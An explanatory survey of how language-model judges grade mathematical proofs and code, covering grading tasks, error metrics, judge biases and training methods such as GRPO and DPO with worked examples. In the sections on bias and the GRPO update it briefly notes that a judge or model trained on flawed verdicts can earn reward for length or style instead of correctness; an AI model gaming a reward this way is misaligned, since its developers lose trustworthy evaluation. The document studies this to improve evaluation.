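# Training and validating AI judges of mathematical and coding answers

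## What is an automatic evaluator, and what is it asked to decide?

An automatic evaluator, or judge, is a language model that grades the output of other language models. It reads a question and one or more responses, then returns a verdict, such as whether an answer is right, which of two solutions is better, or at which step a proof fails. Before the verdict, most judges also write a critique, a passage of reasoning about the response. In mathematics and programming, an answer is often objectively right or wrong, so developers can train and test a judge by checking its verdicts against known answers.

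Judges exist because human grading is slow and expensive. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gathered 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. Marking their 1,860 steps took people more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

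*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the FARE family of judges, defines a judge as a function from an input x = (p, q, R) to an output y = (c, j). The protocol p is the instructions that state the task and the grading criteria, q is the question, R is the set of responses, c is the critique and j is the verdict. The protocol fixes how many responses R contains and what form j takes, so one model can do several grading jobs under different instructions. The protocol can also include an instruction to skip the critique, in which case the output is (∅, j).

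Calling a language-model judge a function is slightly inaccurate, because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution and can therefore return different verdicts on the same input. Some users reduce this variation by setting the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Others draw many judgments and take the majority.

### Five grading tasks

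Suppose a model is asked to find all real numbers x such that x² = 5x. It answers in three steps, numbered from 0 as is usual in this literature.

- Step 0: Write the equation as x · x = 5 · x.
- Step 1: Divide both sides by x, which leaves x = 5.
- Step 2: Since 5² = 25 and 5 · 5 = 25, the only solution is x = 5.

The correct answer is x = 0 or x = 5. Step 1 divides by x without allowing for x = 0, so it loses that root. An evaluator would handle this solution as follows in each of the five tasks that Xu and colleagues distinguish.

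| Task | What the judge sees besides the question | Verdict a good judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | This solution (A) and another (B) that factors x(x − 5) = 0 and finds both roots | B |
| Step-level evaluation | This solution, split into numbered steps | 1, the first faulty step (−1 would mean no error) |
| Verification with a reference | This solution and the reference answer "x = 0 or x = 5" | Incorrect |
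| Verification without a reference | This solution alone | Incorrect |
| Single rating | This solution and a scale from 1 to 5 | Perhaps 3, depending on the criteria |

A pairwise verdict is relative. B wins here because it is right, but the judge would also have to pick a winner between two bad solutions, unless the protocol allows a tie. Developers use pairwise comparison mostly in alignment, to identify which of two responses people would prefer and train a model towards that kind of response.

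Step-level evaluation locates the mistake in a solution. In *ProcessBench*, an early benchmark for this task, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask only for the earliest error, because the status of later steps is debatable. Step 2 above, for example, has correct arithmetic, but its conclusion depends on the bad division. Pandit and colleagues label every step and count anything derived from an earlier mistake as wrong, so steps 1 and 2 both fail under their rules. Step-level judges monitor model outputs for small mistakes and provide step-by-step rewards during training. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies the task to agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, and measures how often a judge and a human annotator pick the same step as the first error.

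A judge that is given a reference answer only has to compare the two answers. Xu and colleagues' prompt instructs the judge to take the reference as true, compare only final answers and ignore any faults in the reasoning. If an answer has several parts, every part must match. So "x = 5" fails when the reference is "x = 0 or x = 5", but a solution that gives both roots passes even if its reasoning is nonsense. Such judges are mainly used in training on problems with known answers, where the same answer can be written in many notations and simple text matching misses some of them.

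Without a reference, the judge has to work out whether the solution is correct. In the example, substituting 5 into the equation gives 25 = 25, so a judge that only tests the stated answer will accept the solution. The judge also has to check that the solution gives all the roots, as the question asked. Judges have to work without a reference whenever someone wants to pick the best of several answers to a new question.

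Ratings from 1 to 5 come mainly from the evaluation of chat assistants. Xu and colleagues gave these ratings the smallest share of their training data and tested this skill on chat benchmarks by measuring correlation with human ratings. Graded scores are also used in mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) has a judge score one student solution using a rubric and a reference answer, much as a teacher gives partial credit. This combines two of the tasks in the table.

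### Scores and written verdicts

A judge that writes its reasoning is a generative judge. The older design is the scalar reward model, which takes a question and a response and outputs a single number. It is a language model with a small added output layer that turns the model's final internal state into a score. The standard training data is pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Lambert gives the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because the probability depends only on the difference. A score trained this way therefore has no absolute meaning.

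For problems with right answers, developers can train an evaluator on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, so that its score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. A process reward model is trained in a similar way but scores each step separately. Its labels come from human experts or from simulation, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step and the label reflects how often it reaches the right final answer. Pandit and colleagues object that such a score measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct.

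A scalar verifier outputs a score without any written reasoning. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from grade-school arithmetic. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it; what percentage of the total did she spend editing? The candidate solution correctly finds a total of 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12% instead of 20%. A scalar verifier gave the solution a score of 0.84. A generative verifier, which wrote out its check of each step, flagged the unit error and gave it 0.25. That score is the probability that the model writes "Yes" when asked, after its critique, whether the answer is correct, averaged over many sampled critiques. Zhang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often writing a critique helps. Lambert reports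 that generative judges tend to score lower than scalar models on the benchmarks built for reward models.

Terms in this area are used inconsistently. Lambert treats "generative reward model" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as the same thing, while *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reserves "LLM-as-a-judge" for general models that receive a grading prompt and no special training. Researchers began with general models of this kind, such as GPT-4. They then found that the verdicts changed with the order and length of the responses and favoured the judge's own writing, and they started to train dedicated judges. They trained these at first on judgments from stronger models and later by reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that most users need a dedicated judge, since the leading general models already get extensive training for this work.

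### Training and selection

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a language model further. The developer supplies inputs with the desired outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make each token of those outputs more probable. For a judge, the desired output is a critique and a verdict. Good critiques are scarce, so developers often use rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes several judgments of each case and is trained only on those with the right verdict.

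Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, on its own attempts, so it needs no example outputs to copy. Each attempt receives a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a check, and is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lambert gives two examples. For a sum of primes, a program extracts the final number and compares it with the correct answer, 77. For a Fibonacci function, unit tests run the code.

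In reinforcement learning, a judge can check answers when a fixed program is too crude. A judge can also be the policy, the model being trained, because its verdict on a case with a known label can be checked, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the dominant method of training pairwise judges, and criticizes it for giving every token of the critique the same credit, whether or not the token contributed to the verdict.

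Most such training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative. An attempt's reward says little until one knows what the model normally achieves on that question. Older methods trained a second model to predict this. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same question and scores each against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a judge in training writes eight judgments of the x² = 5x solution, and two of them correctly reject it. If a correct judgment earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct judgment therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the two correct judgments more probable and the other six less probable, with limits on how much it can change the model. If all eight had agreed,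 every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the case.

In best-of-N, a model produces N answers to a question, a judge scores or compares them, and the user sees the one the judge rates best. The method does not train the model that answers.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

A verifier is a judge that decides whether a single response is correct. It can err by passing a wrong response (false acceptance) or failing a right one (false rejection). If it grades 100 responses, of which 60 are right, it can falsely reject any of those 60 and falsely accept any of the other 40.

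| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The grader's true acceptance rate, the share of right answers it passes, is 57/60, or 95%. Its true rejection rate, the share of wrong answers it fails, is 24/40, or 60%. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is (57 + 24)/100, or 81%, even though it passes two in every five wrong answers.

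Users usually want to know how far to trust an acceptance, and precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, measures this. Here 57 of the 73 accepted answers are right, so precision is 78%. That figure depends heavily on the mix of right and wrong answers. If the same verifier judged 1,000 answers to much harder problems, only 100 of them right, and still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, it would accept 95 right answers and 360 wrong ones, and precision would drop to 21%.

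Accuracy also depends on the proportion of right and wrong answers in the test. The hard part of *VerifyBench* (2025), a test of verification with reference answers, contains 291 right answers and 709 wrong ones, so a program that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. Xu and colleagues list GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of May 2024, at 72.6% on the same set.

Two measures correct for this by giving right and wrong answers equal weight. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the true acceptance and true rejection rates, 77.5% in the example. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

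balanced F1 = 2 × 0.95 × 0.60 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 73.5%

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two rates than a simple average is, so a program that rejects everything gets a balanced F1 of zero but a balanced accuracy of 50%. On the step-level task of *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 56.2% for GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025) but a balanced F1 of only 24.7%. Together, these scores imply underlying rates of about 98% and 14%. Weak verifiers in the study marked nearly every step as correct, so the 14% must be the share of faulty steps that GPT-4.1 caught.

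The vocabulary differs from paper to paper. Zheng and colleagues call the balanced measure "F1", a name that ordinarily means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On their benchmark, a judge also gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the right step. The word "positive" is more confusing, because papers use it in opposite senses. For Pandit and colleagues, and for *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), which applies the same rates to whole proofs, a positive is a correct item, so a false positive is a false acceptance. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also uses the *Hard2Verify* data, but it defines a positive as a proof that contains an error, so a false positive is a false rejection. Recall, the share of positives that the judge identifies, therefore depends on the convention, as does precision. The verifier in the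 table has 78% precision and 95% recall if right answers are the positives, but 89% precision and 60% recall if wrong answers are.

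## What do mathematics and code demand of a grader?

When people compare chat replies for tone or helpfulness, a judge only has to predict which one they will like. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that in early tests on general chat, strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. A proof or a program must also be correct, and its correctness can depend on a single line that looks like all the others.

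Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is wrong because it would also turn 13/34 into 1/4. A judge that checks only final answers would accept the pupil's solution.

The longer an argument is, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each step of a 50-step proof has a 99% chance of being sound, and errors are independent, the whole proof has only about a 60% chance of being flawless. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip of notation. Its experts read each proof to the end because the first error is often not the fatal one.

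Programs hide faults in the same way. A function might look for the largest number in a list by starting from 0 and replacing that value whenever it meets a bigger one. It returns 8 for the list 3, 8, 2, but 0 for the list −4, −1. The loop is standard and the code reads well, so a judge has to think of a list of negative numbers to see the fault.

Correct answers can also look different from one another. For example, 1/√2 and √2/2 are the same number, and two correct programs may have no lines in common. How closely an answer resembles a known solution is therefore weak evidence of whether it is correct.

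### Is checking easier than solving?

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this gap "verification asymmetry". *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to proofs, suggesting that a judge might need less ability than the model that wrote the proof because the judge evaluates an argument that already exists.

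Factoring is easy to grade, because the grader can multiply the factors and compare the product with the original expression. But checking that an answer to x² = 5x includes every root takes most of the work of solving the equation.

Zhou and colleagues tested how far the asymmetry holds for language models. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 general knowledge questions and 901 reading and logic questions, all with known answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters wrote 64 responses each to every problem. The same 15 models then judged samples of these responses without a reference answer. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it on average.

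Judges accepted right answers reliably on easy problems and less reliably on hard ones, while the rate at which they rejected wrong answers followed no clear trend. This may be because, as their critiques show, judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the response, so a judge that got the problem wrong would reject a right answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution, as estimated by another model, GPT-4.1-mini.

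This habit can push a judge's accuracy below chance. If a question has three options and the judge always chooses a wrong one, it rejects every right response. It also accepts any wrong response that matches its own choice, which is about half of them if wrong choices are evenly spread. Its true acceptance rate is then 0 and its true rejection rate is 50%, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance scores on their hardest reading and logic questions. In open-ended mathematics, two wrong answers seldom match, so the same judge would reject almost everything and score close to 50%.

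How often a grader caught errors depended most on the strength of the model that wrote the response. Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba, September 2024) rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B (Meta, July 2024), but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B (Alibaba, April 2025). The researchers compared models only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, so harder problems do not explain the drop. Weaker models contradicted themselves and made arithmetic slips, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and reason consistently from it. Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys may account for some of the difference, since they would make up a larger share of a strong model's few "errors".

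A judge's own solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose steadily as that ability increased. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 percentage points. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before answering, caught more errors on easier problems, but they too struggled more with errors by stronger models.

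In this study a response counted as right if its final answer was right, so the pupil who cancelled the sixes would have passed. Kong and colleagues used newer models to compare solving with checking on whole proofs. Eleven models tried to write proofs for 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, and also judged 91 existing proofs of these problems that experts had marked. A judge got full credit for rejecting a bad proof only if its reasons matched the experts'.

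| Model (all 2026 except gpt-oss-120b, August 2025) | Score for writing proofs | True acceptance | True rejection | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 | 48.5 |

Across all 11 models, the ranking by proof writing correlated at 0.78 with the ranking by true rejection rate, but at only 0.21 with the ranking by balanced F1. Better provers caught more bad proofs, but some also rejected many good ones. GLM-5.2 was the best judge overall despite middling results as a prover. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were so few models and problems.

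A model that can avoid an error may still fail to spot it in a proof it is grading. In the full set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid ones, 99 of which had faulty reasoning or an incomplete structure. Only 28 of the 94 failed proofs it wrote itself had those faults. The comparison is rough because the proofs it graded came from several models, each with its own typical mistakes.

### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

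In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared the same judge's grading on questions it could and could not answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, many of which needed calculation, along with worked answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing chat benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses, failing any with an error. The researchers left out the 14% of cases with no clear consensus.

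Five of the models then served as judges. In the pairwise task, each pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| What GPT-4o saw | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer as the reference | 0.86 | 0.16 |
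| An expert's answer as the reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |

An expert's answer restored most of the agreement on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, so the judge mainly lacked the solution. Those questions were presumably harder, which could also have made their responses harder to grade. The effect was sharper for Phi-4 (Microsoft, December 2024), whose κ on questions it had got wrong was −0.08 without a reference and 0.75 with an expert's. A small judge with an expert reference could outperform a larger judge without one.

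The reference has to be correct. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average agreement was 0.69 when given expert references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o answers that people had checked, and 0.46 with no reference. It was 0.50 with a reference taken at random from another question and 0.21 with one that people had edited to contain an error, so a subtly wrong reference did more damage than an irrelevant one. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references in the chat benchmark had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

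Part of the fall to 0.21 comes from judges following instructions, since a correct response does disagree with a wrong reference. Sometimes a judge detected the error and overruled the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats this as a failure, because a judge told to grade against a reference should follow it even when it conflicts with the model's own beliefs. That rule makes verdicts predictable, but errors in the answer key also become errors in the grades.

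Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges without a reference tended to give too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and in a sample that people marked, the changes were generally for the better.

A reference answer helps a judge less when a question has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference answer helped judges on questions with a single right answer. But when judges checked news summaries against the original article, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision they had gained from seeing the article. Proofs are like summaries in that a valid one may take a quite different route from the reference solution.

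### Two ways to pass a faulty proof

Naik and colleagues read cases where judges had accepted flawed olympiad-level proofs and found two recurring failures. They illustrate both with gpt-oss-120b and report that they were common in all the models they studied. They do not count how often each occurred.

In one, the judge repeats the flawed step and approves it. An invented proof might contain this passage:

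> We know that a > b and c > d. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives a − c > b − d.

The judge writes that the proof subtracts c > d from a > b, obtains a − c > b − d, and is correct so far. It has restated the step without testing it. With a = 5, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 0, the step gives 2 > 4, which is false. Inequalities can be added this way but not subtracted, and the invalid subtraction looks much like a valid addition.

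In the other failure, the judge supplies an argument that the proof lacks. Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n:

> Factor n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1). Two of these factors are consecutive integers, so one of them is even. Hence the product is divisible by 6.

A proof that the product of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 6 might show only that the product is divisible by 2. A judge may add that one of the three integers must be a multiple of 3, and then call the proof complete. The added step is true, but the judge has supplied half the argument. Mathematical skill doesn't prevent this mistake, since the judge needs some of it to fill the gap.

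One of Naik and colleagues' prompts uses this habit by asking the judge to repair the proof, then reject the original if it needed specific changes. To repair the proof above, the judge would have to add the sentence about multiples of 3, which would reveal the gap.

### Position, length and self-preference

Judges also respond to features unrelated to correctness. Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. Suppose a judge can identify the right response in 70% of pairs and picks whichever comes first in the rest. If the right response comes first half the time, the judge scores 85%. If a careless test always puts it first, the judge scores 100%. Its consistent accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge chooses correctly in both orders, is 70%. For this reason, Krumdick and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the judge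 changed its choice.

Length bias usually favours the longer response. This is partly defensible in chat, where a longer reply may be more helpful, but padding does not improve a proof, and a longer proof has more places for errors. Human labels can bring such preferences into training. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the biases in them. Labels based on known answers avoid this problem.

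Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. On average, Krumdick and colleagues' judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, and the gap was largest when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. This could happen even if a judge doesn't favor its own style, because a judge that repeats its error when grading will find that the answers agree. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also cites work linking self-preference to how familiar the text is to the judge.

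Not every study finds this bias. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) had two independent judges re-mark 16,800 answers first graded by Qwen3.6-Plus (Alibaba, 2026), and found no significant bias towards Qwen models in the original grades.

When one response is objectively right, a grader makes an error every time a bias reverses its verdict, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which response is better in a matter of taste. If the verdicts are then used to train a model, the model can earn reward for length or style instead of correctness.

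### What a judge has to do

A judge of mathematics or code has to find the actual flaw, and a correct verdict alone does not show that it has. When Kong and colleagues also required the right reasons, the average true rejection rate across all 888 proofs fell by 12.3 points. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) also scores judges on their reasons, because a judge checking documents against an incomplete record can easily flag the right item for the wrong reason.

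The judge must also accept valid work that looks unfamiliar. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about an equivalent formulation or a step that mathematicians conventionally omit. Telling a judge to be stricter can therefore make it reject more valid proofs even as it accepts fewer invalid ones. The judge needs to distinguish a gap that any competent reader would fill from one that leaves out the substance of the proof, regardless of the order, length or authorship of the responses.

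A grader's verdicts should also be stable. Naik and colleagues have a judge grade each proof three times and count how often all three verdicts agree. If a judge were right 85% of the time and its errors were random, all three verdicts would agree on only about 62% of proofs, but a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. Voting cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time, such as one caused by a misconception about inequalities. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes an earlier study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of human raters.

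## How is a judge trained to reason before its verdict?

A training set for judges usually contains correct verdicts but no critiques. An answer key shows that "x = 5" is an incomplete answer to x² = 5x, and unit tests show that a program fails, but neither shows where the work went wrong. A judge trained only to copy verdicts learns to answer without reasoning. To train one that reasons first, a developer must either find critiques for it to copy or use a method that can teach reasoning from verdicts alone.

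### Critiques written with a solution in view

For *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues had a model write the missing critiques. The critique and the "Yes" or "No" that follows it are both ordinary text, so supervised fine-tuning can teach them together. For a question x, a solution y and K sampled critiques v, the verifier's score is the average probability of "Yes":

score(x, y) = (1/K) × Σᵢ p("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ)

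The main experiments used K = 32. With four critiques and probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the score would be the average, 0.3, so one careless critique would not pass the solution by itself.

Gemini 1.0 Pro (Google, December 2023) wrote the training critiques for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Keeping only the critiques with the right verdict is a weak filter, since a model that guesses is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave Gemini a reference solution, which could be any model-written solution that had reached the correct answer. A verifier built on Gemma-7B (Google, 2024) scored 91.7% when trained on these critiques and 87.8% when trained on critiques written without a reference. In use, the small Gemma verifiers have to find errors without a reference, but they still outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted as a judge.

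The researchers mainly measured how often best-of-N selection produced a correct answer. In the revised version of the paper, selection raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, from 5% to 45.3% on algorithmic tasks such as sorting words, and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems harder than those used in training. A program wrote the training critiques for the algorithmic tasks, so they contained no errors, while Gemini's critiques contained some. Training on several critiques of each solution helped considerably, perhaps because individual errors then mattered less.

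### Imitating a stronger judge

A stronger model can also supply critiques. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models such as o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) pairs of responses with the better one marked, and asked them for reasoning that justified the label. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models (Alibaba, September 2024) on about 8,700 of these explanations.

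The drawback is that the student is trained to continue the teacher's reasoning, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an arithmetic slip that the teacher never makes, it has had no practice at noticing the slip and recovering. Chen and colleagues also warn that imitation tends to make a judge overfit to patterns in the teacher's examples, so they follow imitation with reinforcement learning.

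### Learning from its own critiques

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoided this mismatch by training a judge on its own critiques, using rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They also made their own labelled pairs by having a model slightly alter a question and answer the altered version, then using that answer as the worse response to the original. For example, if the original asks for all real roots of x² = 5x and the altered version asks for all positive roots, the correct answer to the altered version, "x = 5", is a wrong answer to the original.

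Rejection sampling discards every critique that reaches the wrong verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from those too. It takes two critiques of the same case, c⁺ with the right verdict and c⁻ with the wrong one, and minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(c⁺)/π₀(c⁺)) − log(π(c⁻)/π₀(c⁻))])

Here π(c) is the probability that the model being trained gives critique c, π₀(c) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β is a constant. The loss falls as c⁺ gains probability relative to c⁻.

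Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train EvalPlanner, a judge that plans its evaluation, carries out the plan and then gives a verdict. They ran two rounds of training on 22,000 pairs of responses. The critiques used for training stay fixed within a round while the model changes, so the model increasingly learns from text it would no longer write.

### Rewarding the verdict

Reinforcement learning removes this lag, because the judge writes new critiques throughout training. In April and May 2025, four groups published pairwise judges trained with GRPO. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused EvalPlanner's training pairs. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had a judge score both responses from 1 to 10 and compared its scores with GPT-4's. RM-R1 added reinforcement learning to imitation, and *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changed GRPO to counter position bias.

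| Judge | Training data | Reward | Response order | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 22,000 synthetic pairs: 17,000 chat, 5,000 mathematics | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Both orders in the same batch | The 70B judge reached 60.0% consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, up from 48.6% before training |
| JudgeLRM | 100,000 examples scored by GPT-4 | Graded, up to 4.2 | Not part of the reward | The 7B judge scored an F1 of 75.1 against human labels, and a fine-tuned version of the same model scored 68.0 |
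| RM-R1 | Part of an 80,000-pair preference set, plus about 18,000 code and mathematics pairs | 1 if right, −1 if wrong | Not part of the reward | The best 32B judge averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks, and GPT-4o (August 2024 version) averaged 77.7 |
| J4R | Pairs with a known better response | Depends on whether the verdict is right | Compares critiques across both orders | The 7B judge beat GPT-4o by 6.7% on reasoning benchmarks |

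JudgeLRM's reward gives the judge 2 points for ranking two responses as GPT-4 did and subtracts 1.5 for ranking them differently. The judge can also earn up to 1 point for scores close to GPT-4's, 0.2 for a gap between the two scores at least as wide as GPT-4's, and 1 for correct formatting. F1 was 75.1 with this reward, 70.4 without the points for close scores and wide gaps, and 71.3 with an added bonus for longer reasoning. Most of the questions were general requests to an assistant, so these results are weak evidence about mathematics.

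RM-R1 prompts the judge to sort each question into chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes its own grading criteria. For reasoning, which includes mathematics and code, it first solves the problem and then compares both responses with its solution, so an error in that solution can mislead the judge.

J1 gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while RM-R1 gives 1 and −1. The two schemes have the same effect because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which produces the same advantages from both. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts to the 8B version of J1, accuracy changed by 0.1 points on a test of 12,700 pairs but by 6.3 points on one of 205 pairs. The penalty should have had almost no effect, so most of the larger change was probably random variation. Small gaps between judges on small benchmarks may be random too.

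### One GRPO update

Take the two solutions of x² = 5x again. Solution A divides by x and loses the root x = 0, while solution B finds both roots. A judge in training writes four critiques of the pair:

| Critique | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds that A divides by x and loses a root | B | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2. Solves the equation and finds that only B matches | B | 1 | +0.58 |
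| 3. Prefers B because it is longer | B | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4. Substitutes 5, finds that it works, and prefers A for its brevity | A | 0 | −1.73 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, which gives the advantages in the last column. The update then adjusts the model to increase

(1/4) × Σᵢ (1/|cᵢ|) × Σₜ min(ρ × Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ)

Here |cᵢ| is the number of tokens in critique i, and Aᵢ is the critique's advantage. For each token t, ρ is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the judge wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in critique 1 from 0.50 brings no further gain beyond 0.60, and lowering the probability of a token in critique 4 from 0.50 brings none below 0.40. Most versions also subtract a penalty for moving far from a reference model.

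Critique 3 earns as much credit as critique 1, although its reason is worthless. If the right responses in the training pairs tend to be longer, the judge will learn to prefer length. If the right response is longer in only half of the pairs, preferring length will fail as often as it succeeds, and training will favor critiques that find real errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness by also checking whether the errors a judge reports are real.

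### Training with both orders

Xu and colleagues found that as problems became harder, judges more often changed their verdicts when the two responses were swapped, which suggests that they were guessing. This was also true of some judges trained by reinforcement learning. To train their judge, J4R, they present each pair of responses in both orders and sample half of the critiques from each. Each critique then gets the sum of two advantages, one measured against all the critiques of the pair and the other only against those written for the same order.

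Suppose the flawed solution was shown first for critiques 1 and 2, and second for critiques 3 and 4. Critiques 1 and 2 were both right, so their second advantage is zero and each total stays at +0.58. Of critiques 3 and 4, one was right and one was wrong, so their second advantages are +1 and −1, and their totals are +1.58 and −2.73. The update is therefore stronger for the order in which the judge is unreliable.

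J1 uses a simpler remedy, which is to train the judge on both orders of each pair and reward it only when it is right in both. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, the 8B judge had a consistent accuracy of 36.6% after training on one random order of each training pair, 42.0% after training on both orders, and 45.4% when the reward also required being right in both.

Whitehouse and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the task. They trained another 8B judge to score each response separately, and rewarded it when the better response got the higher score. This judge never sees two responses together, so their order can't bias it, and it reached 57.7%. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B (Meta, July 2024), had no training as a judge, but scoring responses separately raised its result on the same test from 32.3% to 46.3%, slightly better than the best pairwise judge of its size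 in these tests. At 70B, pairwise judging and separate scoring both reached 60.0%.

### Judges that run code

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a judge that can run Python while it checks a solution. The judge makes two passes, each with up to three calls to Python. The forward pass follows the solution from the premises and checks each step, and the backward pass starts from the final answer and checks whether it meets the problem's conditions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B (Alibaba, April 2025) on 15,000 sampled checks that had reached the right verdict, then trained it with GRPO on another 50,000 samples. They left Python's output out of the training loss because the model had not written it.

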